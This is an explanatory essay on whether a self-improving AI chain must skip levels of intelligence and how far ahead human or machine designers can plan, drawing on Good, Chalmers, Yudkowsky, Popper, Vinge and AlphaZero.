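# Whether self-improving AI must skip levels of intelligence, and how far ahead a designer can plan

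## The intelligence explosion and what counts as a step

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid increase in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. People usually picture this as a chain. Humans build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine builds a better one, and after enough links the newest machine is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

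The idea of an intelligence explosion leaves open how far ahead a designer can plan. Humans may be able to design the next machine but none after it, while a machine might be able to plan further ahead. The chain of machines may be able to pass through every degree of intelligence, or it may have to skip some. The claim that humans can design only one step ahead has no canonical statement, so anyone who wants to examine it must piece it together from texts that are mostly about something else.

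Modest versions of the feedback loop already exist. Researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, to multiply matrices more efficiently and to write code for new AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case of recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

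### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

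The philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument in smaller steps in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose humans build a machine, M1, that is better than they are at designing machines. Then M1 can design something better than the best machine humans can design. Since M1 is itself a machine that humans can design, it can design a machine better than itself, M2. The same reasoning applied to M2 gives M3.

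None of this requires M1 to know anything about M3. In Chalmers's formal version, AI₀ is the creator of the first machine of greater than human intelligence, AI₁ is that machine, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine AIₙ₊₁ is created by AIₙ and exceeds it by at least δ. If every machine in the series can produce the next, it follows by mathematical induction that the series continues, with intelligence rising by at least δ at each step. The premises relate each machine only to its immediate maker. If each machine improves on its maker by 10%, for example, 49 steps are enough for a hundredfold gain, and no designer has to think about more than one successor.

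The argument does need a link between being smarter and being a better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if smarter systems aren't better designers, or if the gains shrink from one machine to the next. In the last case, whether an explosion happens depends on the growth equations. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for some class of systems that humans can build, over perhaps a hundred steps. Even then, his conclusion holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation, or somebody deliberately preventing the next machine.

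The argument for an intelligence explosion cannot start from the weaker premise that humans can eventually build a machine equal to a human. The AI researcher J. S. Hall points out that such a machine can build another equal in turn, but it does not follow that either of them will improve without limit.

Good's wording also hides a large jump at the beginning, because the famous passage starts with an ultraintelligent machine, one that *far* surpasses humans, already in existence. Whether people get there in a single leap or by many small improvements is a separate question. The inference doesn't depend on the leap, since AI₁ in Chalmers's version only has to be more intelligent than its creator. In principle the chain could even begin below the human level, with a system that was poor at most things but able to improve itself, though Chalmers was not sure that any such system would appear.

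### Seed AI

If each machine only has to design the next, humans only have to get the first one right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, called this first machine, the only one humans design, a "seed AI". In the default scenario of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a single seed AI, designed for self-improvement, goes on to become superintelligent. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), also by Yudkowsky, defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement.

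Yudkowsky did not present this as an easy way to build AI, because a seed AI yields nothing until it has some intelligence to work with. An early one could probably only tune small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supply. For a long time, the programmers would do nearly all the important work. The AI's share would grow until it made the same kinds of improvements as they did, though fewer or worse ones. Some time after that, it might continue without them.

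The same paper distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement, which helps in deciding what counts as a step. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace, but the brains doing the work have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement, in which a constant improver acts on a growing stock of knowledge. In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the improver. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, can modify itself without becoming a better designer. When it runs on its own code, it produces a faster compiler that uses the same techniques as before, so a second pass achieves little more.

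A step is the move from one designer to its successor, the system it builds that takes over the designing. The successor may be a new machine or a modified version of the old one. Good's passage suggests separate machines, one after another, but a seed AI might edit itself continuously, and then where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convention. During the long period when programmers and AI work together, the designer is the whole team.

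Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, and asked whether an AI that climbs one rung can see enough opportunities to reach the next. Like Good's argument, this does not require the AI to see the top. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took up both ideas, quoting Good's passage and introducing seed AI to a much wider readership. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the types of self-improving software and the limits that computation places on them.

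### Step size, planning horizon and skipped levels

People discussing the chain often treat three questions as one: how much more capable than its designer a successor can be (the step size), how many successive steps a designer can settle in advance (the planning horizon), and whether there is any level of intelligence that the chain has to jump over because it can't pass through it. A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ.

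Suppose there are five levels of general problem-solving ability, numbered 0 to 4, with humans at level 0. Every designer can build a successor one level up but can work out nothing about the designs after that. Humans build a machine at level 1, which builds one at level 2, and so on up to level 4. The chain reaches the top level even though every designer has a planning horizon of one, and the humans who started it never knew what a level-4 design looks like.

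If humans could instead build a level-2 machine directly, it wouldn't follow that they could plan the leap from level 2 to level 4. The level-2 machine would make that leap, perhaps using ideas that no level-0 mind can follow. The step size here is two levels, but the planning horizon is still one step. The chain might even end at level 2, if that machine can't build anything better than itself.

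In that example, nothing forced the humans to skip level 1, since they could have built a level-1 machine. A jump is forced only when there is a gap, meaning a level at which no working designer can exist. Suppose level 2 is a gap because every attempt to build a designer there produces a machine that breaks down or can't design anything. Designers who climb one level at a time will stall at level 1. If the level-1 machine can build a machine two levels above itself, the chain runs 0, 1, 3, 4. The jump over level 2 is then forced, but no designer has to plan more than one step ahead.

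Biology has gaps of roughly this kind. Yudkowsky gives the example of the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The code has room for more amino acids, but giving a spare word a new meaning would wreck a complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time, and evolution cannot coordinate changes like that. (The barrier isn't absolute, since a few organisms use variant codes.) Human engineers coordinate changes routinely. But this foresight applies within a single design, and an engineer can have plenty of it while knowing nothing about the design after next.

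Planning horizon and step size are not fully independent. If the humans at level 0 could produce a complete, buildable design for level 4, they wouldn't need the machines in between, and their step size would be four. A long planning horizon can go with a small step size only in special circumstances. The planner might have the later designs but lack the factories or computing power to build them, which the intermediate machines will provide. Or the planner might decide only some property of the later machines, such as that they will shut down when told to, and leave the designs to others. So a planner who can plan far ahead in full detail can usually take large steps too, though the reverse does not hold.

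Even if humans can plan only one step, it does not follow that the chain stops there or has to proceed by leaps. A record of big leaps also does not show that the levels in between were impassable.

### Why "level" is a loose word

The toy chain works because its levels are numbered. Real intelligence has no such numbers, and a careless definition of a level can settle by accident whether levels can be skipped. If the next level is defined as whatever the present designer can just about manage to build, then every step covers exactly one level and nobody ever skips any, but this is true only by definition. The question of skipping is meaningful only if a level is a degree of problem-solving ability fixed without reference to who can design it.

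Fixing it is hard even in chess, where performance is measured better than in almost any other intellectual activity. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. A player with a lead of 100 should win 64% of the points. In general, a lead of *D* means that the stronger player should collect points in the ratio 10^(*D*/400) to 1. The ratings could just as well be exponentiated, so that the ratio between them, rather than the difference, predicted the results. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten discussed this alternative, under the name ExpElo, in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The two systems make the same predictions, but progress that forms a straight line on a graph of Elo ratings forms an exponential curve on a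 graph of ExpElo ratings.

Felten had a stake in the choice of scale. In his preceding post, he had noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and suggested that designing machines might show the same disappointing returns. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. Felten replied that Elo is the natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. That is a fair defence of Elo for running tournaments, but it is less clear why the same scale should be right for measuring progress towards a machine that designs machines.

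The same improvement can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), gives Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, a rating of around 2,700, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. If the two ratings are comparable, the gap of 502 rating points is two and a half skill classes, which sounds like steady progress. The same gap means that Rybka should score about 18 game points for every one that Deep Blue scores, which sounds like an explosion.

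Whether a level has been skipped can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose five players are rated 2000, 2200, 2400, 2600 and 2800. If levels are 200 Elo points apart, the players sit at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no level is skipped. On the exponentiated scale, with the weakest player set to 1, the same players score 1, about 3.2, 10, about 32 and 100. If levels on that scale are 25 points apart, the players sit at levels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the step from the fourth player to the fifth skips levels 2 and 3.

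Sami Liedes, a reader who commented on Felten's post, took the radical view that players can only be ranked from worse to better, and that any numerical scale for their skill is arbitrary. Felten allowed that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures an image-recognition system gets wrong.

Good's argument has the same problem. Chalmers acknowledges that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. If successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130, each new machine beats its maker by ten points. On a logarithmic scale, each gain is smaller than the one before, so it's no longer true that each machine beats its maker by at least the original margin. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence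 well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on intuition about minds nobody has encountered.

Changing the intelligence scale changes the size of a step in points, but not the planning horizon, which counts successors. It also doesn't change whether a jump is forced, if that means there is a stretch between a designer and its successor in which no working designer can exist. Such a gap depends only on the order of the levels, so stretching or squeezing the scale cannot create or remove it.

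Machines can't always even be ranked when there is more than one kind of ability. If one is better at programming and another at persuasion, neither is simply above the other. Yudkowsky describes a mind as having an "ability surface" with hills and spikes, and adds that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. Chalmers similarly gives a version of the intelligence explosion argument that doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. It requires two capacities, G and H. Having more G makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G, and programming ability is a plausible candidate. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake and that rises along with G. If both exist, and humans can build a system with more G than they have, then both G and H explode.

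This gives "level" a more definite meaning, as a degree of whatever ability goes into designing the next system. But an increase in that ability doesn't by itself imply an increase in any other, so each correlation has to be established separately. Chalmers finds a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Some recent models of recursive self-improvement avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently an AI uses its computing power, which is much easier to quantify. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and leaves out the intelligence of each worker.

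## Why humans may be unable to plan beyond the next level

Good's argument doesn't need any designer to plan more than one successor ahead, and there are ordinary reasons to think humans couldn't. The machine after next would probably rest on ideas nobody has had yet, its designer would be smarter than a person, and nobody could test it until its predecessor was running.

No author seems to have combined these reasons into an argument that humans can plan only one step ahead, and the usual accounts set no such limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, describes a chain of ever better designers but doesn't discuss how much of it the people who start it could work out beforehand. Another sceptical essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, comes closer. Its author asks how anyone knows that a given level of intelligence can handle its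 own complexity, and remarks that many humans can't even handle the complexity of a worm's brain. But the author is doubting whether the chain can start at all, and grants that intelligence, unlike evolution, can think ahead.

### A reconstruction of the argument

The argument therefore has to be reconstructed. The philosopher Karl Popper supplied one part and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge another, but neither drew the conclusion. Here, M1 is the machine that humans build next, and M2 is the better machine that M1 builds, as in Chalmers's version of Good's argument.

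1. The design of M2 depends on discoveries that nobody will have made before M1 exists.
2. Nobody can know the content of a discovery before somebody makes it.
3. M1 will be a better designer than any human, the design of M2 will be one of M1's choices, and nobody can predict in detail the choices of an agent smarter than themselves.
4. Designers have to test a complex machine before they can settle its design, and nobody can test M2 until M1, and whatever else M2 relies on, exists.
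5. Therefore humans cannot settle the design of M2 before M1 exists, and their planning horizon is one step.

The two premises about discovery support the conclusion only together, but the premises about prediction and testing could each support a version of it alone. A critic who refutes one of these arguments must therefore still answer the others.

The argument may also imply that humans can't plan M1, since M1 too is untested and depends on discoveries that nobody has made. A defender can answer that humans will make the discoveries needed for M1 themselves, testing pieces as they go, whereas M1 will make the discoveries needed for M2. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the discovery premise much stronger, because humans must now be unable to make the discoveries for M2 without M1, not merely have yet to make them. If people put off building M1 and continued their research for another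 fifty years, they might find out how to build M2 by themselves.

### When the claim is true by definition

A loose definition of "level" can accidentally settle whether humans can plan only one level ahead, just as it can settle whether levels are skipped. If "the next level" means whatever humans can design, then by definition they can't design anything beyond it, and the same would have been true of Stone Age toolmakers.

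*Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article critical of Popper, illustrates this kind of fallacy with a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some questions on a multiple-choice exam, because it is impossible to know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, humans can't design what is beyond their ability to design, but this doesn't show that there are possible machines beyond that ability.

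Counting successors creates a similar problem. Humans with a complete, buildable design for M2 would usually build it straight away, making it the next successor. So if only complete designs count, the planning horizon will almost always be one step, however clever the designer is.

If levels are fixed independently of the designer, the claim is that humans can design machines up to some level by themselves, and that machines can exist above that level but humans can't design them without help from lower-level machines. This could be false, since humans might be able to design a machine at any level machines can reach, given enough time.

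### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws of historical development and to predict the future from them. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives his argument in his own five steps: (1) the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history; (2) scientific methods cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge; (3) so nobody can predict the future course of history; (4) so there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics; and (5) historicism therefore collapses.

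The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper's reason, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

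McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population trends and resource limits but couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. Similarly, even if a human plan for M2 were sound, M1 might find a better method soon after starting work, and then nobody would want to build the old design.

Popper conceded that this short argument was not a logical proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof is sound, it applies to M1 as well as to people. But the discoveries behind M2 would be M1's, and being unable to predict your own discoveries doesn't by itself mean you can't predict someone else's.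 The premise about smarter agents is meant to fill that gap.

Popper's argument also restricts only some kinds of foresight. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics. He excluded only predictions of historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) examined where the critique still goes too far.

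When the argument is applied to AI, its weakest assumption is that M2 needs new discoveries. If M2 were M1's design running on ten times as many chips, humans would already know the design. Logic alone can't settle whether M2 will need discoveries. The Mises Wire article makes much the same point about history. Its author would bet that unforeseen knowledge will shape the future, since it so often has in the past, but treats this as a conjecture from experience and not as something Popper proved. Similarly, the discovery premise is likely to hold somewhere along a long chain of machines, but it isn't guaranteed to hold at the second one.

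### Predicting a smarter designer

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge (1993) drew the general lesson in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology were running into "an opaque wall across the future", because their models no longer applied beyond the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

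Vinge's wall stands at the first superhuman machine, M1, which is not quite where the one-step claim puts its limit. The wall hides everything M1 will do, whether or not M1 builds anything. It applies to M2 because designing M2 is one of the things M1 will do. Suppose an engineer could foresee, in full detail, the design that M1 will eventually produce. The engineer could write that design down today, and so would be as good as M1 at this piece of work. So if M1 really is the better designer, the engineer can't foresee the design in full detail.

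*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky contributed to, makes the same argument using chess. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess cannot predict its exact moves, at least without the help of a machine.

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because someone who can't predict an agent's choices may still perform as well as it does. Kasparov presumably couldn't predict Deep Blue's every move in their 1996 match, but he won it 4–2, as a reader points out under Arbital's *Deep Blue*, before losing the rematch in 1997. A hard problem can have more than one good solution, so humans who can't predict which M2 the machine M1 will build might still find another design that is just as good. Vinge's limit means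 that humans can't foresee M1's choice, but it would take a further argument to show that they can't reach M2's level.

A reader of the *Vinge's Principle* entry objected that a person could, in theory, find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is correct, but it doesn't help the planner much, because working through M1's program by hand is just a very slow way of running M1. The planner would first need a complete design for M1, and would still have to wait for M1's answer.

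The objection shows that "smarter" can mean two different things. Vinge called a mind that works like a human mind but faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that strong superhumanity would be something more. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. If M1 is a thousand times faster than a human researcher but otherwise the same, human researchers could in principle reach its design for M2 by working a thousand times longer. The strong version of the discovery premise requires that humans lack the ability as well as the time, which is true only if M1 has thoughts that no amount of human time would produce.

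Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception to this limit for extremely simple, closed domains, because people may already know the best possible play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligent player could do no better than a careful child. Designing minds is unlikely to be such a domain.

### What Deep Blue's programmers could know

Yudkowsky accepts that a designer can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, but argues that the designer can still know something about the agent. His example is again Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would play against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and compared the resulting positions. In *Vingean reflection*, he writes that this gave them a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively towards that end.

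This combination of ignorance about actions and knowledge about their results is called Vingean uncertainty. It sounds paradoxical, since the result of a game depends only on its moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for any given turn are therefore the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

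Surprises also mean different things. When Deep Blue makes a move that you thought very unlikely, you should suspect that it has seen something you missed, and expect the game to go worse for you than before. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just blundered. So your knowledge that Deep Blue picks moves *because* they lead to winning is additional to anything you know about which moves it will pick. (A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every consequence of its own beliefs, and would have no use for the extra knowledge.)

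The people who build M1 could be in a similar position. Without knowing what M2 will look like, they might justifiably expect M1 to choose a design that scores well by M1's own standard for comparing designs. That expectation gives them some knowledge about the second step, but how good the knowledge is depends on how well they understand how M1 chooses. Deep Blue was an easy case because its programmers had specified how it searched and evaluated positions. People who train a neural network and then try to find out what it has learned know much less about how it chooses. Formally proving such an expectation raises further difficulties.

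Deep Blue was also an easy case because the rules of chess limit what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice facing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it won't knock the board over. A machine that designs other machines may have no comparable limits on its actions. Its makers would have to reason about a much wider range of actions, including many they wouldn't think of.

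### Testing what does not exist yet

The testing premise comes mostly from engineering experience. Vinge expected the software for a human-level machine to involve many false starts and a lot of experimentation. He inferred that hardware substantially more powerful than a brain would have to exist before anyone got the software right. By the same reasoning, the designers of M2 would need a period of trial and error on machines that could run it. M2 might also need things that only M1 can supply, such as new chips, training data or design tools.

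But engineers can sometimes work out an important fact about a machine before they run it. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. If *k* was below 1, the reaction would die away, and if it was above 1, the reaction would grow exponentially. Fermi calculated that the pile would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. The team put in neutron-absorbing rods as they added layer 57, and later drew one out a little at a time. At each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time it would not level off. With *k* at 1.0006, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, until the team shut the reactor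 down after 28 minutes.

Understanding the mechanism mattered because someone who simply piled up bricks to see what happened could have started a reaction that grew too fast to control. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. This kept the growth slow enough to control. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

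How far the testing premise holds therefore depends on how good the available theory is. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood the space of possible thinking machines the way Fermi understood uranium. He didn't hope for predictions as precise as Fermi's, but he hoped to work out whether a self-improving AI would have its own equivalent of *k* above 1, so that each round of improvement led to a larger total gain without levelling off. Answering that would mean predicting something about the whole chain of machines without being able to design the second one.

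### Designs, results, goals and procedures

Planning the machine after next can therefore mean several things, and the premises affect them differently.

| What humans settle in advance | Example from chess | Do the premises rule it out for M2? |
|---|---|---|
| A design: a specification complete enough to build from | The text of Deep Blue's program | Yes, if M2 needs ideas that humans can't reach without M1 |
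| A result: what the machine will achieve | It will beat the world champion | No, but without a good theory or a test it is a guess |
| A goal: what the machine will try to bring about | Winning, not losing | No, but humans can't yet check that M2 has the goal |
| A procedure: a method for producing the later machines | Learning by playing against itself | No, if humans already know enough to write the procedure down |

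Humans can choose the goal and the procedure without knowing what M2 looks like inside. Choosing a goal for M2 is easy, but it may be hard to get M1 to pass that goal on intact.

Procedures are the more serious challenge to the one-step claim. Suppose a farmer decides to sow only the seeds from the tallest plants every year for the next ten years. The farmer doesn't know and couldn't specify which genes the tenth crop will carry, and nobody can test that crop before the ninth has grown. But the plan doesn't require knowing those genes, and it includes a test every year. The farmer has therefore planned how to produce all ten generations without designing any of them.

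### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a much stronger example of planning by procedure. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game and a way of learning, but no human games and no advice about good play. They used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate copy for each. The only setting they adjusted for each game was the amount of random noise, which makes the program try new moves more often.

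At the centre of the program is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, θ, start out random. The network takes a board position and produces a set of probabilities for the possible moves, **p**, and an estimate of how the game will end, *v*. The program doesn't rely on these first impressions. During training, it explores 800 simulated continuations from the position, using **p** and *v* to decide which are worth following, and from this search it works out a revised set of probabilities, **π**. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, *z*, of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Then it adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller:

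(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term containing *z* and *v* is large when the network predicted the result badly. The term containing **π** and **p** is large when the network's initial move probabilities differed from those produced by the search. The term with the constant *c* discourages extreme values of θ. After many adjustments, the network can pick some moves without a search that it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from better initial probabilities and so finds better moves, which the network then learns.

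DeepMind (2018) reports that the program played completely at random at first. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. The full chess training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Counting draws as half a point, it scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 100. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

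Chess has levels that don't depend on who can design what, such as the US Chess Federation's 200-point rating classes. AlphaZero started with random moves and became stronger than the best existing programs, which were already well beyond any human. One human plan took it through all these levels, without anyone at DeepMind designing separate versions for club players, masters, and so on. If planning includes planning a procedure, then humans can plan beyond the next level in chess.

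The finished chess program fits the premises fairly well. Its skill depended on discoveries that the programmers hadn't given it. It found the twelve openings most popular with human players on its own, then beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of them. Its makers couldn't have predicted its moves, and nobody could have trained the final network until earlier ones had played the games it learned from. Go is an even clearer case. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the game from records or from self-play. People were able to write a procedure that produced a strong Go player without being able to write down the player's design.

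A defender of the one-step claim could reply that AlphaZero is a single machine that humans designed and that then learned a great deal, so their horizon was still one step, though an unusually large one. Whether this is right depends on how one counts steps. AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, trained in rounds, and a new version took over only if it won more than 55% of its games against the best version so far, which looks like a chain of successors. AlphaZero dropped these contests and kept updating one network, so one could count either a single machine or 700,000 tiny steps, one for each round of adjustments. The defender can choose to count a single machine, but then the claim hardly restricts what humans can achieve by planning, since one step took them past every level of human chess.

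AlphaZero had advantages that a designer of intelligent machines would lack. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate the consequences of any sequence of moves. It could also use the rules to score every finished game immediately, without human judgement, and it played 44 million games in nine hours of training. To find out whether M2 is a better designer than M1, one might have to wait and see what M2 builds, which would be too slow to repeat on that scale.

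DeepMind could settle the procedure in advance, but had to run it to learn how far it would go. Earlier attempts gave little reason for confidence. NeuroChess, a 1990s program that learned to evaluate positions with a neural network, won only 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. Chess programs using the older form of AlphaZero's search were much weaker than those using the standard method, which many people believed was inherently superior. The procedure was also itself a discovery of the kind Popper had in mind. It grew out of the work on AlphaGo, and there is no reason to think the makers of Deep Blue could have written it down in 1997.

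The most important difference from an intelligence explosion is that AlphaZero's levels were levels of skill at chess. A stronger network did produce better games to learn from, but the learning procedure was written by people and stayed the same throughout. By the ninth hour, the program could beat any chess player in the world, but it was no better at designing chess programs than when it was moving at random.

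## Whether a machine could plan further ahead than its makers

A machine that, unlike AlphaZero, could design AI systems would have several advantages over the people who built it. It could inspect its own code, think faster, copy itself to run many experiments at once, and keep exact records of everything it had tried. Most of these advantages would shorten the generation time, which is how long a designer takes to produce a working successor. It is less clear whether they would also lengthen the planning horizon.

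Suppose one machine can plan only one step ahead but completes a step every week, and another designer can plan three steps ahead but takes a year over each. If each step makes the one taking it 10% better at designing, then after a year the machine has taken 52 steps and is about 140 times as good as it was, while the slow designer has taken one step and is 10% better. Yet the slow designer can describe what it will build over the next three years, and the machine can't predict what it will build two weeks from now.

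### Speed, copies and records

An AI can become more capable by thinking faster or by thinking better. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) treats speed as the easier of the two, because engineers have been making hardware faster for decades. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. It would need much less time for each step, but if it reasons the way a person does, whatever stops a person from foreseeing the machine after next will stop it too.

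The exception is when the only obstacle is time. A human team might be able to work out the design after next in twenty years, but not try because the next machine would be running long before they finished. A mind a thousand times faster could do the same thinking in about a week. If the next machine took two months to build and test, that mind could spend those months designing the one after. Speed could therefore let a designer plan further ahead if thinking became much faster while experiments stayed slow.

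Loosemore and Goertzel doubt that experiments would hold an AI back for long. They argue that research labs complain about scientists being scarce and expensive, not about experiments being too slow, and that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached both limits at once. This is a fair point about today's labs, but experiments can become the limit once there is no shortage of scientific thinking. Suppose a step takes ten weeks of thinking and two weeks of experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from twelve weeks to just over two, and after that only faster experiments would help much.

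Copying is the advantage that humans can match least. People have to train every expert from scratch, but an AI that had become an expert could copy itself to form a whole team. The team could compare a hundred variants of the next design in the time it takes to test one. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain that this is no substitute for time, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster of chips only allows more experiments in each round. Copies therefore mostly speed up the current step or improve its result.

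Copies could also plan for results that haven't come in yet, with each copy assuming a different outcome. But the number of copies needed grows quickly. If each round of experiments can turn out in ten ways, covering every outcome takes 10 copies to plan one round ahead, 100 for two and 1,000 for three.

With exact records, a machine designer can avoid repeating failures and restore an earlier version of itself. Records may also help it plan further ahead than speed or copies would, since a designer that knows how a thousand past changes turned out can make a reasonable guess about the next few. But those guesses are only good while later machines resemble earlier ones, and detailed records of steam engines would not have helped anyone plan a jet.

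### Understanding its own design

Access to its own code helps an AI only if it is smart enough to understand its own design. Loosemore and Goertzel regard this level of understanding as the one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion. A machine that could run a household might not have it, because the machine would have to be good enough to work in an AI research laboratory. Until such a machine exists, progress can go no faster than human thinking allows.

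However, understanding how a thing works is different from knowing how to improve it. A music student can analyse a Bach fugue note by note and still be unable to write a better one. Similarly, a complete account of how a mind works might contain no hint of how to build a smarter one.

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an AI which understood its software as well as people do could improve it far beyond what they had managed, partly because it could connect directly to programming tools, such as those that check whether code is correct. That would make it a quicker and more careful programmer, but it isn't obvious that it would have better ideas. As a fallback, they suggest that an AI defeated by the complexity of its software could build faster hardware instead. An intelligence explosion may then still be possible, but faster hardware does little to extend how far ahead the AI can plan. The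 fallback also makes the prerequisite seem less absolute, since an AI doesn't need to understand its own mind to run it on a faster chip.

The essay predates the success of large neural networks, for which "its own design" can mean either the program that trains the network or the weights that the training produces. Engineers write the program, which is fairly short, and understand it well. The weights are billions of numbers in which the network's abilities lie, and people understand them only in part. The AI is in much the same position. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's AIs to people, who don't understand the tangle of neurons in their own skulls. It adds that a later AI might learn to read and edit its weights, or work out how to build a different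 kind of AI that can understand itself.

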